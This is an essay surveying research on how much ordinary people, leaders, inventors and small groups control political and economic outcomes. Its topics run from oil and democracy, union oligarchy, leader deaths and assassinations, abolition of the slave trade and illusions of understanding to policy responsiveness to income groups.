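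Peyton (2013), in a review of *Carbon Democracy*, the book that grew out of the article, places the physical properties of oil at the centre of Mitchell's argument. Mitchell denies that fuels determine politics, and some of his examples suggest that governments mattered at least as much as the fuel. In 1948 Iraqi oil workers shut down K3, a pumping station where two major pipelines divided, and held it for two weeks. The oil company surrounded them with machine guns and armoured cars and cut off their food. When they marched on Baghdad, the police arrested them. K3 was as good a place to stop the flow of energy as any British railway junction, but British railwaymen had votes and legal unions, while the Iraqi workers were demanding basic political freedoms.

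Iran is an even clearer exception. In late 1978, striking oil workers cut the country's production by well over half and cost the Shah most of his income. They were few but very hard to replace. Their strike helped bring down his dictatorship a few months later, although the government that followed was hardly a democracy.

Coal miners helped to win the vote in Belgium and may have done so in some other countries, but their work was neither necessary nor enough for democracy. Hitler came to power in Germany even though it had some of Europe's largest coalfields and best-organised miners. New Zealand let all adults vote in 1893 without having relied on mass coal strikes.

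### Governments that don't need taxes

If being needed gives people power, citizens should have less say where the government can fund itself from oil. The political scientist Michael Ross tested this in "Does Oil Hinder Democracy?" (2001), using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He compared how democratic each country was with how much it had relied on oil exports five years earlier, allowing for income, religion and how democratic it already was. By his estimate, oil dependence as high as Nigeria's or Kuwait's lowered a country's score by about 1.5 points on a 0-to-10 democracy scale.

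Ross suggested that oil money lets a government keep taxes low, buy support and pay for a large security force. The point about taxes is closest to the argument about leverage, and he examined it separately in 2004. He found that governments tended to become more democratic when taxes rose relative to the services people got in return, but not when taxes simply took a larger share of income. This suggests that people may demand a say when they feel they are paying too much for what they get.

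An experiment in Indonesia supports part of this explanation. In a study published in 2013, the political scientist Laura Paler encouraged some of 1,863 people in one district to think of local government money as their taxes, and others to think of it as a windfall. The first group was more willing to monitor the government and act against its leaders. But the difference disappeared when people had better information about how officials spent the money, so citizens don't necessarily need to pay for a government before they will try to control it.

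Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed Ross's main result in "Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?" (2011). Saudi Arabia was already an absolute monarchy when it struck oil in 1938, so comparing it with Denmark shows little about oil's effect. Haber and Menaldo therefore compared countries with their own past, in some cases as far back as 1800. They found that countries did not become less democratic as they relied more on oil and minerals, and in many of their tests the countries became slightly more democratic.

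Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied in 2014 that the oil industry had changed around 1980. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit, so many governments with plenty of oil earned little from it. Then these governments nationalised the industry. When Andersen and Ross reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data, they found that oil did make countries less likely to become democratic after about 1980. Their explanation is plausible and fits the idea that the government's income matters more than the oil itself. But they offered it after seeing results that went against them, and it leaves only a few decades of evidence.

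Oil seems to help dictators stay in power more than it weakens democracies. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and its citizens kept the vote even though the state could then manage with less of their money. Where people don't already have democratic institutions, oil may make them harder to get. In Qatar, citizens pay no income tax and foreigners do most of the work, so the rulers hardly need their citizens as either taxpayers or workers. The rulers still provide citizens with free health care and well-paid government jobs. Citizens live well, but they couldn't do much if the rulers withdrew these benefits.

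### Who controls the union

All this leverage is collective. A miner who went on strike alone in 1912 would have lost his job, so miners needed unions, which had to be large, disciplined and able to bargain for everyone at once. Miners could then lose control of their unions.

Robert Michels, Weber's younger colleague, gave the classic account of this problem in *Political Parties* (1911). He had been a member of the German Social Democratic Party, which claimed to be the most democratic party in the country, and he noticed that the same few people always ran it. A party with hundreds of thousands of members needs full-time officials. They soon know more than anyone else about its money and rules, and they control its newspapers. Most members are grateful to them and too busy to attend meetings. An official who used to be a metalworker doesn't want to go back to the factory, so he becomes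 cautious about anything that might endanger the organisation, such as a general strike. Michels concluded that every large organisation ends up under the control of a few leaders, which he called the "iron law of oligarchy".

The British general strike of 1926 fits Michels's argument quite well. According to Cliff and Gluckstein, the minister of labour told the Cabinet on 11 May that the strike was still spreading in many areas. The next day, the TUC's leaders called it off without the miners' agreement. The leaders may have been right that the unions would soon run out of money, but most of the people on strike had no say in the decision.

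The most famous test of Michels's law is *Union Democracy* (1956), by Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman (the sociologist whose equations for power were described earlier). They studied the International Typographical Union, which represented printers in North America. Two permanent parties competed for the union's top offices, and members regularly voted out their leaders, which should have been impossible under Michels's law.

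Lipset, Trow and Coleman interviewed several hundred members of the International Typographical Union in New York to find out why the union was democratic. Printers earned nearly as much as their officials, so a president who lost an election could go back to the print shop without much hardship. Printers often worked at night, which made it hard to see people outside the trade, so they spent their free time together in clubs and sports leagues and talked about union politics. Local branches were fairly independent, so opponents of the leadership could start by building support there.

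One such union refutes an iron law, but not a strong tendency. Lipset, Trow and Coleman chose the printers because they were unusual, and thought that few other organisations would meet the same conditions. Most unions had one ruling group and no organised opposition. Michels also assumed too quickly that leaders who are hard to remove will ignore their members. Even entrenched union leaders need members to pay dues and go on strike, and leaders who win nothing may end up with no members.

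### Miners, servants and printers

In 1911 Britain had more domestic servants than coal miners. Wealthy families relied on them every day, but the servants never came close to winning a national minimum wage. Most worked alone or with a few others in somebody's home, which made it hard to organise. A family could usually replace a maid within a few weeks, and if it couldn't, only that family was affected. Miners, by contrast, worked alongside hundreds of others, lived in the same villages and produced the coal that every other industry used.

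The miners' success varied with how easily the country could do without their coal. They won large pay rises in 1972, when most of Britain's electricity still came from coal and pickets stopped fuel from reaching power stations. They won again in 1974, soon after the price of oil quadrupled. The prime minister, Edward Heath, called an election over the dispute and lost his majority. By 1984 the next Conservative government had stockpiled coal at the power stations and arranged to burn more oil. Many miners in Nottinghamshire also kept working. After a year on strike, the rest went back without an agreement.

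The printers were better organised than almost any other workers, but they couldn't stop computers from taking over typesetting. In 1974 New York's printers let the big newspapers automate in exchange for jobs for life. They still had enough leverage to protect their own jobs but not the trade, and in 1987 their union merged into a larger one for telephone workers.

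## How much leaders, inventors and small groups change outcomes

A single miner could do little about his pay in 1925, while Stanley Baldwin could decide whether the government gave way. Baldwin's own effect is harder to judge, because another prime minister facing the same low coal stocks might have made the same decision. To measure one person's effect properly, we would have to run history with and without that person.

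The best available evidence on how much individuals matter comes from cases where chance removed someone or kept them in place. A leader's fatal heart attack is useful because it has little to do with the state of the economy. An ordinary change of government would be misleading, because voters often throw out a government during a recession, and the new leader would then get credit for a recovery that would usually have happened anyway.

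### Leaders who died in office

Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, studied 57 national leaders who died of natural causes or in accidents between 1945 and 2000. They compared economic growth in the five years before each death with growth in the five years after. Growth should fall after a good leader dies and rise after a bad one does, so the average change might be zero even if leaders matter a great deal. They therefore tested whether the changes, in either direction, were larger than each country's normal ups and downs.

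Let *J* be the average squared change in growth around the deaths, divided by the average that ordinary fluctuations would produce. In their model,

*J* = 1 + *Tθ*²(1 − *ρ*)/*σ*²

Here *T* is the number of years on each side of the death, *σ* is the typical size of yearly fluctuations in growth, and *ρ* is how closely successive leaders resemble each other. The effect of leaders, *θ*, is the extra growth from a leader one standard deviation better than average. If leaders make no difference, *θ* is 0 and *J* is 1.

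Jones and Olken found that *J* was about 1.31. With *T* = 5, *σ* = 6 percentage points and *ρ* = 0, this makes *θ* about 1.5 percentage points a year. Over ten years in office, that would leave average income about 16% higher. As a check, they moved the dates of the deaths back by five or six years and found nothing unusual, which is the expected result if the deaths caused the changes.

The effect was larger for autocrats, at about 2.1 points a year, and strongest among those who ruled without political parties or a legislature. Jones and Olken found no detectable effect in democracies. Under the formula, this could be because democratic leaders have little power over growth, or because they have plenty but tend to resemble their successors, in which case *ρ* and *J* are both close to 1. When a prime minister dies, for example, a colleague from the same party usually takes over. Either way,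 the country would have grown at much the same rate without that leader.

The poorest countries also showed no effect, even though many had autocrats. Jones and Olken suggest that weak state institutions may limit what a leader can do there. The sample is too small to confirm this, but it fits Weber's point that trained officials give great power to whoever controls them.

Leaders can greatly change outcomes without getting the results they wanted. Mao launched the Great Leap Forward in 1958 to overtake Britain in steel production, but it led to a famine that killed tens of millions of people. China's economy grew by 1.7% a year in the data for Mao's rule and 5.9% a year afterwards.

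It is also hard to tell which leaders made a difference. *Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2020) found that few individual leaders' estimated contributions were statistically distinguishable from zero. Leaders can matter in general even if no one can identify the good ones, which is discouraging for voters trying to choose one.

### Assassins who missed

In November 1939, bad weather stopped Hitler from flying home from Munich, so he left a beer hall early to catch a train. Had he stayed another 13 minutes, a bomb would probably have killed him. Jones and Olken (2007), in *Hit or Miss?*, used this kind of luck to study what happens when a leader is assassinated. They found 298 attempts to assassinate national leaders between 1875 and 2004, of which 59 succeeded. Their main comparison is of the 251 attempts in which the assassin used the weapon, because chance largely determined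 whether the leader then survived.

A year after an assassin killed an autocrat, the country was 13 percentage points more likely to have become a democracy than if the assassin had missed. The gap was about 19 points after ten years but much smaller after twenty. On a second measure, whether later leaders took office lawfully, there was still a gap of 21 points between 11 and 20 years after the attack. In democracies, killing the leader made no difference on either measure. An assassination could therefore change an autocracy's institutions for a decade or two, though the data can't show whether the change lasted for generations.

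Jones and Olken estimate that the average effect of an assassination attempt on democracy is close to zero. About three-quarters of attempts fail, and failure seems to make democracy slightly less likely, perhaps because surviving leaders tighten their control. The estimate of the average effect is less reliable than their main result because it compares countries where someone tried to kill the leader with countries where nobody did.

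Many assassins wanted something else. Gavrilo Princip, who shot the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne in 1914, wanted the South Slavs to leave the empire and unite. They did so in 1918, though hardly through any plan of his, after a war that killed millions. The country they formed broke up in the 1990s.

### Monarchs and parliaments

Hereditary monarchy is another source of chance, because a king inherits the throne regardless of his ability. *History's Masters* (Ottinger and Voigtländer, 2025) uses ability ratings for 339 monarchs in 13 European states between about 1000 and 1800. Frederick Adams Woods, an early twentieth-century scholar, made these ratings from historical accounts. One problem with the ratings is that historians may call a king able because his country did well.

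Ottinger and Voigtländer used inbreeding to study how kings' ability affected their countries. Royal families often married relatives, which lowered the mental ability of some of their children, although nobody at the time knew this. Carlos II of Spain was as inbred as the child of a brother and sister. About half of this came from his parents being uncle and niece, and the rest from marriages between relatives in earlier generations. Inbreeding therefore worked a little like a lottery that gave some countries abler kings than others, and Ottinger and Voigtländer used only the differences in ability that it predicted.

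By one estimate, a European ruler whose ability was one standard deviation higher expanded his state's territory by about 16% during his reign, and its urban population by about 14%. Able rulers fought fewer foreign wars but won more of their battles. However, rulers often gained territory by taking it from each other, so these gains show that individual rulers could change borders, not that Europeans as a whole had more control over their future.

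Monarchs' ability mattered when they were fairly free to act as they chose, but its effect was close to zero when they faced substantial limits on their authority, mostly from parliaments. In England, more able rulers did better before 1600 but not afterwards, as Parliament grew stronger through the Civil War and the revolution of 1688. The estimate for constrained rulers is less reliable because inbreeding predicts their ability only weakly, but simpler comparisons showed the same pattern.

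Constraints on a leader reduce the leader's control and may increase everyone else's. A French peasant under Louis XV had no say in whether his king was competent, but suffered if he wasn't. An English landowner could help elect members of Parliament, who could refuse the king money. Very few people had the vote, so the English peasant had no such influence, but Parliament may still have given him some protection from a foolish king.

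When a king loses control, each of his subjects gains too little to notice. Several hundred members of Parliament shared the control that the king lost, and each had only a small chance of deciding anything. A country could thus gain collective control even as the most control that any one person holds falls. The studies of leaders don't measure this gain. They show only that one person matters less to the fate of a country that constrains its leaders.

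### Whether someone else would have invented it

The classic reason to doubt that individual inventors have much control over the long run comes from Ogburn and Thomas's *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922). It lists 148 inventions and discoveries that more than one person made independently at about the same time. The steamboat had five claimants, according to a passage that Kevin Kelly quotes in *Progression of the Inevitable*. Ogburn and Thomas concluded that inventions do not depend on any one inventor and become inevitable once the preconditions are in place.

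In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, the American sociologist Robert Merton argued that a discovery becomes almost inevitable when the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough people are working on the problem. According to the blog (Roughly) Daily, by 1961 he had found 261 cases of multiple discovery, where people make the same discovery independently.

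Lists of examples can't establish how often people make the same discovery independently, so Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* draws on studies that counted cases across whole fields. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists, 1.2% said someone had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were halfway through their projects on average, the risk of being beaten over a whole project was about 2.5%. In a later study of structural biology, where teams register their results before publication, two teams had worked independently on the same thing in 2.9% of cases. Among American patents, the rate was at most about 0.02%.

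These rates imply that many ideas would stay undiscovered for a long time if their discoverer gave up. If the chance that somebody else publishes an idea is 3% a year, the chance that nobody does within 20 years is 0.97^20, or about 54%. At 2% a year, it is about 67%. This calculation treats all ideas alike, but Clancy thinks people rediscover important ideas much more often than minor ones because more people are looking for the important ones.

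Wars are another test because they cut scientists off from one another. Clancy describes research on the First World War which found that papers from the two sides grew less similar in subject each year. After the Cold War, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis asked a Soviet colleague about a problem that had stumped him for 20 years. Nobody he had asked in America could help, but Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems.

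An inventor can also affect the form and timing of an invention that somebody else would eventually have made. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, but Leibniz's notation was easier to use. British mathematicians kept Newton's out of loyalty for more than a century, which is partly why they fell behind the rest of Europe. A cure for a deadly disease that arrives ten years earlier saves people who would have died in those years, even if people a century later would have had the same cure anyway.

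Inventors often can't foresee the effects of their inventions. Thomas Midgley and his colleagues developed CFCs for refrigerators in 1928 because the existing refrigerants were poisonous or caught fire. CFCs made homes safer, as they intended. Midgley died in 1944, thirty years before anyone suspected that the chemicals destroyed ozone.

### The burden of knowledge

Kings and inventors existed long before modern specialisation, so most of the evidence above concerns it only indirectly. Benjamin Jones, who also co-wrote the studies of leaders, examined it directly in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009). He argues that each generation adds to what people know, so newcomers have more to learn before they can contribute anything new. They can study for longer, or learn a narrower field and work with people who know the others, but either way one person achieves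 less alone.

Jones tested this with American patents from the last quarter of the twentieth century. Inventors' age at first patent rose by about 0.6 years per decade, the average team grew by about 17% per decade, and inventors became less likely to move between fields. Teams were also larger in fields where inventions drew on more previous work. Telephones and air travel might have made teams grow over time by making it easier to work together, but that wouldn't explain this difference between fields.

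Academic research shows a similar trend. Stefan Wuchty, Jones and Brian Uzzi reported in 2007 that the average paper in science and engineering had 1.9 authors in 1955 and 3.5 in 2000. A 2015 paper on the mass of the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, had more than 5,000. Together, the physicists could measure something that none of them could have measured alone, but each had a tiny part in deciding what to measure and how.

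This is some of the best evidence that specialisation itself, rather than population, reduces what one person can do. But specialisation may also make people harder to replace. If only six people in the world understand a certain class of proteins, a discovery about those proteins may be delayed for a long time if one of them retires. Clancy reports low rates of simultaneous discovery, which fits this. A specialist may therefore be harder to replace than an eighteenth-century inventor, but influence a much smaller matter.

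### Small teams and disruptive work

Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans studied whether small teams still start new lines of work in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019). They used more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. Their measure depends on how later work cites a paper:

*D* = (*a* − *b*)/(*a* + *b* + *c*)

Here *a* is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, *b* is the number that cite both, and *c* is the number that cite only the references. If *a* is 6 and *b* and *c* are both 2, *D* is 0.4. A high score suggests that the paper replaced earlier work, and a negative score suggests that it built on earlier work that people still use.

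Wu, Wang and Evans found that smaller teams tended to score higher on disruption. Most of the difference remained when they followed the same people between small and large teams, so it can't be explained only by unconventional people preferring to work alone. Small teams were also riskier, since their work took longer to attract attention and often never did.

If small teams disrupt more and teams are growing, science might be getting less disruptive. Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk claimed in 2023 that it was. On a similar index, they found that the average score of 45 million papers fell by more than 90% between 1945 and 2010. They also found that the number of highly disruptive papers stayed fairly steady, so the average fell because the number of other papers grew.

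Critics replied that much of the decline comes from faulty records. If a database is missing a paper's reference list, the index counts no later papers as citing those references, so *b* and *c* are 0 and the paper gets the highest possible score of 1. Such gaps are more common for older papers. Modern papers also have longer reference lists, so a later paper is more likely to cite one of the same works. Park, Leahey and Funk answered that the decline remains when they correct for missing references. The dispute is unsettled, and the claim that small teams are more disruptive relies on the same kind of index.

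### A committed quarter

Scientists can start something new without persuading the general public, but changing a custom usually requires many people to change together. In 2018 Damon Centola, Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Andrea Baronchelli reported an experiment on how many people it takes to start such a change. They set up ten online groups of 20 to 30 people. In each round, the software paired people at random and showed each pair a photograph of a face. The partners earned money if they gave the face the same name. Each group soon settled on one name.

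Centola and colleagues then brought in people who used a different name whatever anyone else did. These people made up about 15% to 35% of each group. The old name survived when they were less than a quarter of the group, but most of the others switched when they were about a quarter or more.

A simple calculation, not from the study, shows why the change can be so sudden. Suppose each ordinary member uses whichever name most of her last 12 partners used. If 15% of the group is committed to the new name, the chance that at least seven of those 12 partners used it is about 0.07%. If 25% is committed, the chance is about 1.4%, roughly 20 times as high. Each person who switches makes the next person more likely to switch, so a few early changes can spread to the whole group.

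The experiment gave the minority nearly ideal conditions. Nobody cared which name won, everyone gained by agreeing, people met at random, and there was no equally stubborn rival group. The number of people who make up a quarter also grows with the society. In a foraging band of thirty it is seven or eight, whom one persuasive person might win over in a few evenings, but in the kitchen fitter's country of 50 million it is 12.5 million.

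### The campaign against the slave trade

On 22 May 1787, twelve men, nine of them Quakers, met in a London printing shop and formed a committee to end Britain's slave trade. British ships were then carrying tens of thousands of captives across the Atlantic every year, and the trade had powerful defenders in Parliament. Yet Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and passed a law to end slavery in most of the empire in 1833.

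The twelve built on earlier efforts. Quakers in Pennsylvania had already turned against slavery, and Black people in London were campaigning against it. In 1783 Olaudah Equiano, who had bought his own freedom, alerted the campaigner Granville Sharp to the case of the *Zong*, a slave ship whose crew had thrown more than 130 captives into the sea. The killings had become public because the ship's owners made an insurance claim for the dead.

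Specialised trades helped the campaign. The owner of the shop, James Phillips, printed the campaign's pamphlets, and Quaker merchants distributed them through their business contacts. Thomas Clarkson, the committee's most active member, went through shipping records and found that about a fifth of the sailors on slave ships died, which embarrassed politicians who had called the trade a training ground for the navy. In 1791 and 1792, by Clarkson's estimate, some 300,000 people stopped buying sugar from the West Indies, which they could not have done if they had grown all their own food. But the Atlantic slave trade would not have reached that scale without specialised shipping, credit and insurance.

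In 1792 about 390,000 people, roughly 4% of the population of Great Britain, signed petitions against the slave trade. Most of them could not vote. The House of Commons voted to end the trade gradually, but the Lords delayed, and war with France then stalled the campaign for years. In 1806 a maritime lawyer, James Stephen, helped to revive the campaign with a bill that stopped British traders from supplying slaves to foreign colonies. Supporters presented the bill as a way to weaken the enemy, and it ended much of the trade before Parliament voted to abolish it in 1807.

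Historians still disagree about how much the campaigners mattered. Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain gave up slavery when its Caribbean colonies were in economic decline. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave trade was still profitable when Parliament banned it, and most historians now accept at least that part of his case. Enslaved people also helped force abolition by rebelling. They overthrew slavery in what became Haiti, and tens of thousands rebelled in Jamaica at the end of 1831, less than two years before Parliament voted to abolish slavery.

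It is also uncertain whether somebody else would have done the same. Denmark decided in 1792 to end its own slave trade, which suggests that the idea did not depend on twelve men in London. But the Netherlands never had a comparable movement, though it was rich, commercial and largely Protestant. It did not free the slaves in its Caribbean colonies until 1863. In *Moral Capital* (2006), Christopher Leslie Brown argues that the British campaign owed much to the loss of the American colonies, which made people anxious to restore the nation's moral reputation. If he is right, the campaign could easily have started much later or not at all.

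Clarkson probably came as close as anyone in this history to individually controlling a long-run outcome. He aimed at a particular change, worked for it for decades and lived to see it. But he and the committee attacked the trade before slavery itself because they expected that planters who couldn't buy more slaves would treat their existing slaves better and eventually free them. Most planters did neither, and campaigners had to start again in 1823. When Parliament abolished slavery, it paid £20 million to the slave owners and nothing to the people they had enslaved.

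The result has lasted so far. Other countries' ships carried some three million more captives to the Americas after 1807, but one government after another banned the trade and then slavery itself, ending with Mauritania in 1981. Despite these bans, the International Labour Organization estimated that about 28 million people were still in forced labour in 2021.

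## What citizens understand and how much say they have

Few of the people who signed the 1792 petitions against the slave trade had been aboard a slave ship, so they had to rely on what Clarkson and the other campaigners told them. Voters now rely on other people's knowledge for far more. Psychologists have found that people often don't notice how little of this knowledge is their own, which is a problem because people need to foresee outcomes in order to control them.

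### Feeling that one understands

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, then both at Yale, published the best-known experiments on this in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure:

1. Participants learned to use a 7-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zip and a can opener.
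3. They wrote step-by-step explanations of four of these.
4. They answered a question that required a real grasp of the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again.

People gave themselves lower ratings after trying to explain. The first experiment had only 16 participants, all graduate students, but Rozenblit and Keil got similar results with other groups. People overrated themselves much less on facts, film plots and procedures such as cooking pasta, so the effect isn't just general overconfidence. Later researchers found the effect in other adults, including experts, and in children. *Knowing the limits of one's understanding* (Mills and Keil, 2004) reports two studies, each with 48 children from each of three school years.

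*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* offers a kinder interpretation, that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts work. Many people who can ride a bicycle will draw one with the chain around both wheels, which would make it impossible to steer. But voters don't operate a tax system the way they ride a bicycle, so they have no practical skill to make up for not knowing how it works.

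The same thing happens with policies. Sloman's *Ignorance and the Community of Knowledge* describes an experiment on proposals such as a flat tax and sanctions on Iran. People felt they understood a policy less well after explaining how it would work, but not after listing their reasons for supporting or opposing it. The researchers who ran the experiment also reported in 2013 that explaining a policy made people's opinions more moderate. Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio failed to replicate that effect in three attempts, although ratings of understanding fell again. People can apparently discover that they understand a policy less well than they thought without becoming more moderate about it.

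Steven Sloman, a cognitive scientist at Brown University, thinks people overrate their understanding partly because they don't separate their own knowledge from everyone else's. He and Nathaniel Rabb tested this in *Your Understanding Is My Understanding* (2016) by inventing natural phenomena, such as a new kind of glowing rock. They told some participants that scientists understood the phenomenon and others that scientists did not, but explained it to nobody. The first of the four experiments had 69 participants, according to Brown University (2016). Participants rated their own understanding low throughout, but slightly higher when scientists supposedly understood the rock. The difference disappeared when the scientists were keeping their explanation secret, so the effect seems to depend on whether people think they could get the knowledge if they wanted it. Fullerton, Sloman and Chan found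 the same effect in China in *Evidence for a Community of Knowledge Across Culture*.

This resembles Weber's description of a streetcar passenger who believes he could find out how the streetcar moves. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may also count information they could get from a search engine or an AI as their own knowledge.

Sloman also cites an Oklahoma State University survey in which over 80% of Americans supported mandatory labels on food containing DNA, which nearly all food does. Many respondents may have answered without thinking, but a law based on their answers would do nothing that its supporters wanted.

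None of these experiments shows that specialisation has made people's understanding worse, because nobody ran them on people in less specialised societies. Foragers and small farmers also use techniques that they can't fully explain. In the Amazon, people grate and wash bitter manioc and leave it for days before eating it. This removes cyanide, but a cook can learn the method from her mother without knowing why it works.

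### Improving a wheel without understanding it

In 2019 Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi reported an experiment on whether technology can improve without anyone understanding it. Students in France tried to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. They could slide a weight in or out along each of the wheel's four spokes. The wheel's speed depended on how close the weights were to the axle and where its centre of mass was at the start.

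The students worked in 14 chains of five. Each student had five tries, and everyone after the first in a chain could see the previous person's last two designs and their speeds. Afterwards the students predicted which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs.

The first students' final wheels took about 29 seconds on average, and the fifth students' took about 25, most of the way to the best possible time. Students scored better than chance on the test of understanding, but the fifth students did no better than the first. In another 14 chains, where students could also pass on a written theory, the wheels improved at about the same rate. Most of the theories were incomplete or wrong, and students who inherited a theory about one of the two factors understood that factor better and the other one worse.

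The finding about understanding is less secure than the finding about speed. François Osiurak and colleagues partly repeated the experiment in 2021 and found that understanding did increase as the wheels got better. The anthropologist Olivier Morin, quoted in Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, called the original experiment "very clever" but pointed out that the students hadn't moved the weights at random, as they tended to avoid obviously bad designs.

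The students had some control by Chin and colleagues' definition, since they watched how the wheel responded and reliably made it faster. They could do this with little understanding of the wheel because everyone agreed on the goal and a stopwatch gave them the result within half a minute. Someone designing a pension system or a constitution may wait forty years for the result, and by then the people who judge it may want something different from it. Trial and error can still improve such institutions, but it gives the people making the first attempts very little foresight.

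### Relying on other people's judgement

Voters may not need to understand policies if they can follow someone who does. Keil (2010) argues in *The Feasibility of Folk Science* that scientists' knowledge is also full of gaps, and that science succeeds because they learn to draw on what others understand. Sloman points out in a University of Illinois article that patients do something similar with doctors.

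In 1988, California voters faced five competing proposals to reform car insurance. The political scientist Arthur Lupia surveyed 339 of them as they left the polls in Los Angeles County. Those who knew hardly anything except which proposals the insurance industry supported voted much like those who knew the details. Voters who knew neither the details nor the industry's position voted differently.

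Medical Xpress (2016) reports Sloman's advice to prefer scientists without financial conflicts to industry groups. That is sensible, but voters can also learn from a biased source if they know what its bias is. California's insurers were useful to voters because everyone knew what the insurers wanted.

Shortcuts work less well when voters follow a party regardless of what it proposes. In experiments published in 2003, the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen showed students either a generous or a harsh welfare plan. Liberal students supported even the harsh one if they read that Democrats backed it, and conservatives supported the generous one if Republicans did. They mostly believed they had judged the plan on its contents.

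Shortcuts help voters a good deal but don't fully replace knowledge. Larry Bartels, another political scientist, estimated in 1996 how Americans would have voted in six presidential elections if they had all been as well informed as the best-informed people of the same age, income, education and so on. The typical voter's chance of supporting a given candidate would have changed by about 10 percentage points. These differences partly cancelled out across voters, but incumbents still did nearly 5 points better than they would have with fully informed voters, enough to change the winner of a close election.

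How much advice helps voters depends on whether they can choose the right adviser. Suppose one adviser is right 90% of the time and another 30%. A voter who always follows the better one is right 90% of the time, but a voter who can't tell them apart and picks one at random is right only 60% of the time. By the formula for mistaken votes given earlier, the second voter does a quarter as much good as the first. The California voters had a known interest to guide them, but voters have much less to guide them when experts disagree about effects that nobody will see for decades.

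### Whose preferences become policy

Even a well-informed public might have no influence on what its government does. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page tested how much influence the public has in the United States. They used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 on whether Americans favoured a particular change in national policy. For each question, they estimated support among people in the middle of the income distribution and among people at the 90th percentile, who are more often well-paid professionals than billionaires. They also scored how strongly interest groups supported or opposed the change, and checked whether the change happened within four years.

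The table shows how strongly each group's preferences were linked to policy when Gilens and Page tested each group alone and when they tested all three together.

| Group | Tested alone | Tested together |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Affluent citizens | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Average citizens seem influential only when the preferences of the affluent are left out of the analysis. Gilens and Page concluded that ordinary Americans mostly get what they want only when richer people want it too. The government adopted about 18% of the policy changes that one in five affluent people supported, and about 45% of those that four in five supported.

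It is hard to separate the effects of the two income groups in Gilens and Page's study, which newspapers reported as showing that America was an oligarchy. The groups want much the same things, with a correlation of 0.94 before Gilens and Page corrected for survey error and 0.78 afterwards. Bashir (2015) ran a simulation in which average citizens had a real influence of about 0.4, and reported that Gilens and Page's method wrongly put it near zero more than 20% of the time. Gilens replied in 2016 that Bashir had generated about 50,000 artificial datasets and thrown away some 95% of them, keeping a set in which average citizens happened to look weak. When Gilens removed this filter and corrected another error, the method made this mistake less than 1% of the time, which seems to refute Bashir's result.

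Even so, the middle class got its way almost as often as the rich when the two disagreed. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When do the Rich Win?*, used the same data and found that majorities of the two groups agreed on 89.6% of the policies and disagreed on 185. The rich got their way on 98 of those 185 and the middle class on 87, or 47%.

The middle's 47% win rate is weak evidence of near equality, because most proposals fail whoever supports them and the middle preferred to leave things as they were in 107 of the 185 cases. The government adopted 60 of the proposals. If it had picked those 60 at random, the middle would have won about 53% of the time. The government adopted 37% of the changes that only the rich wanted, compared with 26% of the changes that only the middle wanted. With so few cases, chance could account for much of that gap.

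The poor did somewhat worse than the middle or the rich, mostly because those two groups blocked policies the poor favoured, Branham and colleagues found. Peter Enns adds in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015) that income groups tend to rank policies in the same order, and that there is much more room for unequal treatment between strong supporters of different parties than between income groups.

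Gilens and Page's three groups together also explained little of what government does, accounting for about 7% of the variation in outcomes. According to Bashir, 23% of changes happened even when neither income group wanted them.

Other rich democracies look similar or slightly worse. Elkjær and Klitgaard, in *Economic Inequality and Political Responsiveness*, collected 1,163 estimates from 25 studies in 2021. Overall, policy followed the preferences of the rich more closely. The gap was much larger in studies that put several income groups into one model, as Gilens and Page did, than in studies that tested each group separately. To most researchers' surprise, it was smaller in the United States than elsewhere, although American campaigns rely far more on private money. Elkjær and Klitgaard suggest that something common to all these countries may explain the gap. The reason may be that better-off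 people vote more, or that surveys measure poor people's opinions less accurately, which would make poor people look less influential than they are. However, Gilens reported similar levels of error across income groups in his data.

There is fairly good evidence that the affluent have more influence than other people, but much less that the middle class has none. Researchers who compare class interests with taxes and spending even find the opposite. Mads Elkjær and Torben Iversen concluded in 2020 that the middle class largely gets the redistribution it wants, and that its power has stayed stable while incomes have become more unequal.

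All these figures concern groups of millions of people. Even if the middle class won every dispute, the kitchen fitter would still have only a tiny share of its influence. The studies also cover only questions that polling firms chose to ask, and they stop after four years, so they can't show who decides which options come up or whether a policy lasts.

### Whether people feel they have a say

The American National Election Studies has the longest series on how much influence people feel they have. In 1952 it began asking Americans whether they agreed that "people like me don't have any say about what the government does". Agreement was 31% that year, 27% in 1960 and 41% in 1968, and it has gone up and down since. Agreement with a related statement, that public officials don't care much what people like me think, rose from 25% in 1960 to 66% in 1994. When Pew Research Center asked a similar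 question in 2023, 83% of Americans said elected officials didn't care what people like them thought. The two surveys used different methods and wording, so the rise since 1994 is uncertain, but the rise since 1960 is much too large for wording to explain.

The same Pew survey covered 24 countries, and in the typical country 74% of respondents said officials didn't care. In late 2023 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, asked how far the political system "allows people like you to have a say in what the government does". On average across 30 countries, about 30% gave a clearly positive answer. Some measures have fallen over time, but agreement that "my voice counts in the EU" rose from under a third of EU citizens in 2013 to 56% in June 2019, just after a European election.

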